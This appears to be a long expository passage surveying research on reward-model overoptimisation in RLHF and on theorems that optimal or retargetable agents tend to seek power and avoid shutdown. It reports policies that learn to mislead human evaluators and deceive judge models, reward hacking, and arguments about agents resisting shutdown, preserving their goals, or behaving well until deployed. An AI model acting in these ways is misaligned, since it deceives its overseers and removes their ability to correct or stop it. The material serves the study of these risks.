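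### The same formula without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy without a reward model, so they might seem to avoid overoptimisation if it comes from exploiting one. They rearrange the exact solution of the RLHF problem so that the reward of an answer is, apart from a constant, β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. The best-known algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), substitutes this expression into the usual training objective for reward models, so it can train the policy directly on the human comparisons.

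Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, models did best after seeing a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

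Part of the reason is that many different policies fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The training objective depends only on how the probabilities of these two answers have changed relative to each other. If they start out equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely is optimal, even one that gives almost all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

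Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning described the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, their formula for best-of-n, did about equally well, so these data can't distinguish between the two. *RePO* (2025), which also trains without a reward model, found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits GPT-4 win rates even when d is the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers, rather than a distance from the starting policy. The formula may fit this many curves more because a hump with two adjustable coefficients is flexible than because the curves share a mechanism.

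### Fitted and derived laws

The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the curve extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, which adds a third coefficient, but the best-fitting exponents were so small that the result was almost a logarithm.

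The defect matters if one uses the formula to plan. Developers often collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The final score is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a score of 1.8. Ten rounds over the same total distance would give 5.9, and adding more rounds would raise the score without limit, because each new reward model lets the policy repeat the impossibly steep first stretch of the curve. Gao and colleagues therefore note that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

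Their best-of-n formula has the opposite problem, since it implies that the gold score eventually falls without limit. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them. As n grows, the selected answer must converge on the one the proxy scores highest, and that answer has a finite gold score. The curve must therefore level off, though perhaps far beyond any n that anyone will try.

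It is possible to derive the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, consider an ideal optimiser that multiplies the probability of each item by e^(tr), where r is its proxy score and t is the pressure. Let s be t times the standard deviation of the proxy scores. For small s, the average human rating rises in proportion to s, and the KL divergence is about s²/2. The rating therefore rises in proportion to √KL. Keeping one more term in each expansion gives

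$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\,\mathrm{KL},\qquad A=\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{rating},\text{proxy})}{\mathrm{SD}(\text{proxy})}$$

This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with A for α and B for −β. B depends on whether items with extreme proxy scores have better ratings than average, with a correction for skewed proxy scores. B can be positive or negative, so the derivation doesn't imply a decline. The ideal optimiser is the exact solution of the RLHF problem, a form of reinforcement learning, yet near the starting point it oddly follows the shape Gao's team fitted to best-of-n.

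Choi and colleagues tested the law on sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the others' as the truth. The team estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the effect of shifting weight towards high-scoring items among the rest. At a divergence of 0.10 nats, the average rating of the summaries rose by 0.215, and the typical prediction error was 0.017 with both terms and 0.031 with A alone. For translations, the rise was 0.85, and the errors were 0.085 with both terms and 0.130 with A alone.

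The ground truth here is human judgement rather than a gold model, but the optimisation pressure is extremely gentle. Even best-of-2 has a divergence of about 0.19 nats, which is almost always outside the range that Choi and colleagues checked, whereas Gao's curves extend to at least 10 nats. Close enough to its start, any smooth curve is well approximated by the first two terms of its expansion. The derivation does not explain why two terms were still enough at 10 nats, which is an empirical finding about Gao's models.

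Choi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO, using one reward model as the proxy and another as the true reward. It achieved about half the gain of the ideal optimiser at the same KL divergence, so KL divergence did not determine the gain even under this mild optimisation.

### Larger policies and more accurate judges

Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised in almost the same way, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This held for both a small and a large reward model. The paper acknowledges that two policy sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

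Later results are mixed. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model did worst. It moved furthest from its starting point at a given penalty strength, and its performance declined almost immediately. The largest model's performance hardly declined when it was trained with IPO. With direct alignment, however, the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy also means a better reward model.

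Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, kept the judge and the policy separate. They trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges, and measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Two smaller policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. The largest policy also reached the highest peak, so it improved more before it deteriorated. Gao's peaks are measured in KL divergence rather than training steps, so the results may be compatible if larger policies increase their KL divergence faster per step. Either way, a training schedule that is safe for a small policy may be too long for a large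 one.

The same experiments cast doubt on the usual practice of choosing a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reason first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answer at once, but the latter produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3 per cent accuracy.

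The gold model also answers at once, so it may share biases with the quick judges, which seemed to work best. Another, larger language model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the policies with quick judges in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories that the gold model rated highly began with the same line.

### How much pressure the data can support

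Gao and colleagues found no simple relationship between the coefficients and the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues instead derived a limit first and then tested its shape. In their model, the true values of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. Somebody has compared M pairs of responses without knowing which would be good or which prompt would come up. The starting policy uses no information about the values, so its average value is the mean of the bell curve. The gain Δ is how far the average value of a better-informed policy exceeds this mean.

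The first half of the proof concerns the divergence K. For any quantity f, its average under a new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response exceeds the average, for some positive t. Under the old policy this amount follows a bell curve, for which the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Hence

$$t\Delta\le K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

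This is the bound given earlier, and the best choice of t reduces it to σ√(2K).

The second half ignores K and asks what the comparisons can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z, the excess of the best admissible response that appears in the data (or zero if that is larger). The average number of such responses is at most 2pM. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. In that sum, the zero contributes 1 and each response contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average, so

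$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right]\le\log(1+2pM)+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Both limits apply, so

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

More data therefore brings severely diminishing returns. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9σ and a million limit it to 5.4σ, which multiplies the ceiling by only about 1.4. If p is 0.01, because few comparisons are relevant to any one prompt, the ceiling starts lower and the same increase in data multiplies it by 1.8. Pressure stops raising the ceiling at a divergence of about log(1 + 2pM), which is 14.5 nats for a million comparisons at p = 1.

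The bound does not predict a decline. In the model, the ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true value given the comparisons. Any policy's average score on this proxy equals its average true value, so optimising the proxy never lowers average true value. The theory therefore explains the initial rise with √K and a plateau, but a fall requires a proxy whose scores differ from the expected true values given its data. Trained networks evidently produce such scores, for reasons outside the model.

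Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model achieved at any n. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained the 97 to 99 per cent of the variation between reward models mentioned earlier when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent with realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Each fit used only ten reward models, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

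Because a and b are free, the fits test the shape of the law but not its constants, which may well be wrong. The best of 8,192 responses has a divergence of about 8 nats, so at p = 1 the bound would stop depending on the data beyond about 1,500 comparisons. The measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, which suggests that real reward models learn much less from each comparison than the ideal chooser does. The toy model treats the values of responses as independent, so the ideal chooser learns nothing about new responses from comparisons. Every response in the test was new, so the reward models must have judged them using similarities between responses, which the toy model leaves out, as does Marklund and colleagues' first theorem. It is unclear why the shape still fits, and nobody has yet tested it with human preferences.

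### Errors that the gold model shares

In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so on that prompt the gold curve shows an improvement where most people would see a mistake. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it covers only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that second mismatch on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The model was rewarded for programs that passed two very simple tests, because people in a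 pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

After RLHF, evaluators' approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points on the programming task. The models were hardly more often correct. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For programs it rose by 18 points. If Wen and colleagues had used human approval as the gold score, their curves would have shown successful training. People with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but developers also collect ratings from people in a hurry.

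A policy can mislead a gold model in the same way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with a gold judge of about 120 billion parameters and proxy judges of 1.7 to 14 billion. Proxies that score an answer directly produced the familiar pattern of a rising proxy score and a falling gold score. With proxies that reason first, the gold score rose very high, but the outputs showed that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge, although the team had added instructions to guard against this. One policy with 8 billion parameters also won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that used a different judge.

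Gao's team had thought its own models were too weak for such manipulation, but here the policy fooled a judge about fifteen times its size. The policy need not have planned to deceive, since reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score.

Researchers can measure the true objective without a judge when answers are checkable. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training on legal questions, with accuracy as the true objective. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward was −0.35, −0.34 and −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50, 44 and 33 per cent. With so few questions, the first drop in accuracy could be chance, but the total drop could not. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

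The recorded KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, far less than that of best-of-2. If this figure is for whole answers, as Gao's are, a policy can lose much of its accuracy while barely changing. But many implementations of this kind of training record the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word). If this one did, the divergence of an answer several hundred tokens long would be a few nats, and the decline would fall within the range of Gao's curves.

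## Theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of almost any kind would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same aims, because those aims help with so many goals. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet into computer hardware to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics replied that such fears project human drives onto machines.

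Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. The first is that power helps with most goals, and the second is that most agents pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Agents that do pursue power may also want very little of it. Most people hope to be paid every month, but hardly any want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

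*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove part of the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power. It treats intelligent agents as ones that act optimally, defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and counts the goals for which keeping options open is the best choice.

### Ten places to end up

Suppose an office robot at its charging point can either switch itself off for good or roll into a hallway with nine rooms, each with a door that locks behind it. The robot must end up either off or in one of the nine rooms, so there are ten possible final states. The charging point and the hallway bring the total to twelve states in the Markov decision process that models this environment. The robot's goal has not yet been specified.

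A plan's visit distribution is its list of discounted visit counts, as in the theorems on reward hacking. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the plan "go to room 3" gives 1 visit to the charging point, 0.9 to the hallway and 8.1 to room 3. Switching off gives 1 visit to the charging point and 9 to the off state. Once each state has a reward, these counts determine each plan's value. The optimal value V* of a state is the highest value of any plan starting there.

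To measure how well it can do at goals in general, Turner and colleagues average this over a distribution D of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The definition subtracts the reward of the present state, R(s), because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches one. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the hallway the robot can pick the best of nine rooms, and the largest of nine such draws averages 0.9, so the hallway has a POWER of 0.9. The off state offers no choice, so its POWER is 0.5, the average of a single draw.

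These numbers depend on D. If D always gives a reward of 1 to being off and 0 to everything else, the off state has a POWER of 1 and the hallway has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues wanted to say that the hallway is more powerful without choosing a particular distribution, so they needed to define "most" distributions.

### Swapping the rewards

They define the orbit of a reward function as the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. They say an action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative.

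Suppose the robot cares only about its long-run average reward and no two states have the same reward. It will go to the final state with the highest reward. The twelve rewards can be assigned to the twelve states in about 479 million ways. The off state has the highest reward of any final state in exactly one tenth of these permutations, and the robot stays on in the rest. In general, if shutdown leads to one final state and staying on leads to N others, the robot stays on in N/(N + 1) of the permutations, which is two thirds when N is 2 and 99.9 per cent when N is 999.

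The proof works by relabelling. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for room 1 gives room 1 the highest reward, so the robot stays on. Repeating the swap recovers the original function, so no two reward functions lead to the same swapped one. At least as many permutations therefore favour staying on as favour switching off. The same swap works with each of the other rooms, and the results never overlap, because the location of the highest reward shows which room was swapped. Each permutation that favours switching off thus has nine counterparts that favour staying on.

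The theorem requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, so having more options is not enough. Irregular randomness in an environment can easily prevent this. Suppose shutdown has a certain outcome, while staying on offers only two gambles between outcomes A and B, one with a 70 per cent chance of A and the other with a 70 per cent chance of B. Shutdown is the best choice in four of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes, because a certain 9 beats a 70 per cent chance of 10.

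The agent must also be far-sighted. If the robot cares only about the next step, it compares being off with being in the hallway, and each is better under half of the permutations. Turner and colleagues prove a theorem for every discount factor, but it needs symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. Their broader results assume that the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

Nine tenths of the permutations also favour ending up somewhere other than room 3, so the count isn't specific to shutdown. Shutdown is different because it is irreversible, so an agent that doesn't want to stay off has to avoid being switched off at all. In a building with ordinary doors, a robot that didn't want to stay in room 3 could enter and leave again, so it would have no reason to avoid the room.

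It does not follow from the definition of POWER that optimal agents seek it. In one of the paper's examples, with evenly spread rewards, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet going north is optimal with a probability of only one third. This can happen because POWER averages how well an agent could do, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it beats the alternatives.

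Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Real agents are rarely optimal, and the paper's appendix shows why this matters. Under some policy, you would buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. Similarly, a state where two actions among trillions lead to wonderful outcomes has high POWER, although an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find them.

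*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) found that the relabelling proof does not require optimal choice, only a decision rule that can be redirected by changing its goal. A rule is n-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever it favours A, n permutations of its goal make it favour B instead, with no overlap between the permuted goals obtained from different original goals. At least n/(n + 1) of the permuted goals in each orbit then make B at least as likely as A.

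In the example, a simplified Pac-Man can either be killed by a ghost at once or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. The table compares three decision rules across the six ways of assigning the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Reward maximiser | Reward minimiser | Satisficer's chance of survival |
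|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | survives | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | survives | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | survives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | survives | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | dies | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | dies | 100% |

An agent following any of the three rules survives two thirds of the time on average, and so does an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random. This is because, averaged over all the permutations, any rule that depends only on the rewards picks each outcome equally often. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for several other rules, including best-of-n sampling from outcomes drawn at random, where the number of draws doesn't affect the average. Unlike the trouble in the models of Goodhart's law, which comes from optimisation pressure, the tendency to survive is present here with no pressure at all, and its strength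 depends on how the modeller has divided up the outcomes.

The agent does need enough ability to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this by contrasting driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that moves at random soon gets eaten.

Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for AI agents because its rewards are sparse. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to its reward could make it go elsewhere. Suppose that a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the first room contains a key and a later one contains a sword. An agent that values the key more than the sword may stay in the first room, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better, should be more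 retargetable still. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods in general become more retargetable as they improve, and that this will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

This makes the argument depend on the training process rather than on the agent. The theorem applies if swapping the rewards of two outcomes also swaps what the trained agent does. Researchers can test this in a simulated environment by swapping the rewards and training again. The condition may well fail for some training methods. For example, a system trained to imitate people has a built-in bias towards what people do, and its training has no reward function in which to swap rewards.

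### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose rewards at random, so training might rule out the dangerous permutations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal, called the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin in an earlier experiment, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

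Krakovna and Kramar place the trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so permuting those rewards always gives another goal that fits the training. The relabelling proof therefore works again.

Suppose the agent collects a reward r_off once, at shutdown, and a reward r each time it visits some other state. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to that state. If the agent prefers shutdown, r_off must be at least rV. With a high enough discount factor, V is greater than one, so r_off is greater than r. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on worth at least r_off × V and shutdown worth only r, so the agent stays on. With n such states to swap with, the agent prefers to avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals.

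This model is even less favourable to shutdown than the robot's, because the agent collects the shutdown reward once rather than for ever. Suppose the agent could instead stay in either of two other states, the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and V is 10. Even when shutdown has the reward of 10, staying on is worth 50, so staying on is better under all six permutations. The result also depends on the sign of the rewards. If they are −1, −2 and −3, staying on is worth at most −10 and shutdown at least −3, so shutdown is better under every permutation. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by assuming that no reward is negative.

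The most important assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. This makes "reach the coin" no more likely than "reach the coin, except in buildings the agent has never seen, where it should break the windows". In effect, it assumes that an agent learns nothing about unfamiliar states from familiar ones. Marklund and colleagues' bound on safe objectives depends on a similar independence between outcomes. Neural networks do generalise, though CoinRun shows that they don't always do so as their developers would like. Turner has objected that the result stops applying once a network has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to learn some goals rather than others that fit the data equally well. A possible reply is that even goals shaped by such a bias would reflect whatever earned rewards in training, and that staying in operation and keeping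 control often earn rewards. That is plausible, but it depends on what training rewards and no longer on the count of goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that Krakovna and Kramar replace an idealisation about optimality with one about compatibility with training.

### What the count takes for granted

All these theorems attach rewards to states or outcomes, but a goal could instead depend on everything that happens along the way. As an extreme case, suppose the robot has two commands, "switch off" and "carry on", and its reward depends on the exact sequence of ten commands it gives, including any that have no effect because it is already off. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 512 begin with "switch off". If every sequence can have its own reward, exactly half of the permutations of those rewards make switching off at once the best choice.

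Hardly anyone would write such a goal. Turner agrees that goals drawn at random from all those defined over complete histories might show no convergence, but he argues that real reward functions are much simpler. They usually add up rewards over time, so an agent that stays safe can keep earning more. This defence is reasonable, but the argument now depends on what people's reward functions are like rather than on a count of all possible goals.

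The result also depends on what the modeller counts as a single state, even if the building and the robot stay the same. Suppose the robot can switch off with its arm in any of 90 positions, and the modeller counts each as a separate final state. With only nine rooms to stay on in, about 91 per cent of the permutations then favour switching off. If the modeller also distinguishes the arm's 90 positions in each room, there are 810 ways to stay on, and the share favouring shutdown falls back to 10 per cent.

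Counting permutations also weights them equally. This applies the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the equal weighting in a footnote, and add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suspect that doing so may still be hard.

Finally, the theorems use a reward function to represent what the agent wants. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training, and the trained network need not pursue it. Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely and expect different rewards to produce different internal goals. Their theorem carries over to those goals only if permuting the rewards permutes the goals in a similar way.

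### Thorstad's objections and the best replies

Thorstad objects that the theorems support the wrong step of the argument for catastrophe, a problem he calls "premise shifting". They concern an agent's reluctance to be shut down. In the argument, this reluctance explains why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. POWER in the technical sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might seek, for example, to save the whales.

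The best reply is that resisting shutdown is dangerous whatever the agent's final goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees, for example, depend on people being able to switch the agent off. This makes the theorems relevant to safety, but it doesn't fill the gap Thorstad identifies, since an agent could avoid shutdown by hiding a cable. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Christian Tarsney, by contrast, argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of near-absolute power.

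The second objection uses the dependence on states to propose a way of making agents safe. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If the robot can count any of 90 kinds of sheep for ever, Dreamland has 90 final states and the rooms have nine, so Dreamland is the better option under about 91 per cent of the permutations. Thorstad argues that if the count is a good guide to behaviour, developers can solve the problem by telling their agents about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, we can infer little about an option's appeal from its number of states, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

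A defender of the theorems should accept the second half of the dilemma and count only goals about the outside world. Under such goals, the 90 dreams have the same value because they leave the outside world in the same state, so they count as one outcome against nine rooms. The restriction isn't arbitrary, since developers want agents that get things done in the world. This defence works, but it adds a substantive premise about which differences agents care about, and without that premise the mathematics supports Dreamland just as well as survival.

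Thorstad's last objection is that permuted goals are "motivationally inert". His example is an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have had them instead.

The best reply is in Krakovna and Kramar's paper. The permutations they count change only the rewards of states that training never reached, so the training data can't exclude them, and given those data alone, the agent could easily have had those values. Thorstad answers that capable systems learn more from their data than this argument allows. When he asked OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. This shows that the model understood the moral objection,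 but it is much weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act, because a system can know what people want without sharing their aim.

### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic criticism in an online discussion with Alexander Turner, the lead author of both theorem papers. He argued that safety researchers should not think about optimal policies at all, and compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet rather than to skill. The optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons that best served reproductive fitness, and people who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which does not help predict what real people do. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game *StarCraft*, but he could say with confidence that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the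 world.

Turner replied that optimal agents are a simplified case that researchers should understand before adding realistic detail, and that some learning algorithms provably converge on the optimal policy. Ngo answered that almost none of those proofs cover the neural networks people actually use. He added that a simplified model can be worse than no model if it describes a different phenomenon.

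Turner accepted that some arguments from optimality are bad. If the laws of physics granted godhood to anyone who performed some absurdly complicated series of actions, performing them would be optimal for most goals, but no real agent would find them. He thought shutdown was different, because people can easily see that most goals go better if the agent survives, so an intelligent agent should see it too. Similarly, one can predict that Garry Kasparov won't allow a checkmate in two moves, even without knowing how he will open the game.

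This is a good answer to the criticism that real agents aren't optimal. Ngo's other criticism, that agents may not learn the kind of goals the theorems count, is harder to answer. A randomly initialised network trained on a random reward might get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. Networks might also be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan. An agent of that kind could do well in training without aiming to stay switched on. Retargetability doesn't answer this criticism, because it has to assume that changing the reward makes training produce a correspondingly different agent.

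Turner later conceded the point to Ngo, writing that "not listening to you about this point was a serious error" and that it had made his work much less useful. Elsewhere he said that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. He didn't withdraw the mathematics, and he still thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that plan with an internal utility function, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

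Despite his criticism, Ngo takes the danger of power-seeking seriously. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), his paper as lead author, argues that misaligned agents with broad goals would behave well in training because they expect supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and would seek power more openly once deployed. Because this argument starts from goals that a network has learned, it needs no theorem about optimal policies, but it does need evidence that training produces such goals. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

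## Agents with random goals: two philosophers' models of instrumental convergence

The power-seeking theorems mostly concern agents that collect rewards in a Markov decision process. Two philosophers have since modelled instrumental convergence in decision theory, where a goal can be any ranking of the ways things might turn out. Both draw an agent's desires at random and work out what it would rationally do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but is mostly false. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, written partly in reply, Christian Tarsney defends more of the thesis, especially for agents that could gain almost complete control. Much of the difference comes from whether the agent is modelled as caring only about the final outcome or also about how it is reached.

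### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia and a list of possible worlds, each a complete way things might turn out. Sia's desires assign each world a number, and Sia chooses the option with the highest expected number. Nobody knows the numbers, so Gallow draws them at random. The numbers for different worlds are drawn independently, from distributions that have the same average and are symmetric around it. For some results, he also assumes that these distributions are all the same bell curve.

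In a single choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Any set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world valued 3 points above the average is instead valued 3 points below it, and so on for every other world. The mirror image is just as probable as the original, and it reverses Sia's preference. So if Sia has to decide whether to seize a power station, and will have no further choices to make, the chance that it seizes the station is one half.

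With three or more options, Sia favours those that leave less to chance. The expected number for a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages vary less than single draws, so a gamble is less likely to come out on top. With bell curves of standard deviation σ, the expected number for option A has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{w}P_A(w)^2}$$

where P_A(w) is the probability of world w if Sia chooses A. This is σ for a certain outcome and 0.71σ for a fair coin flip. If Sia can have one certain outcome or either of two coin flips, all leading to different worlds, it takes the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin flip about 32 per cent. Gallow also proves that when n options lead to different worlds, each has a chance of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. In a choice among three, no option can have a chance below 25 per cent.

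A series of choices produces a larger bias. In one of Gallow's games, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and no uncertainty, Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10, the same fraction as for the robot that could switch off or enter one of nine rooms. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle such a series, but two of their approaches give the same probability in this game. A resolute agent picks a whole plan at the start and keeps to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

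Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will definitely choose a. It could end up with a and its old desires, b and its old desires, or a and new desires. If the numbers for these worlds come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time. The calculation assumes that Sia judges the change by its original desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the general idea, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

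### From these biases to catastrophe

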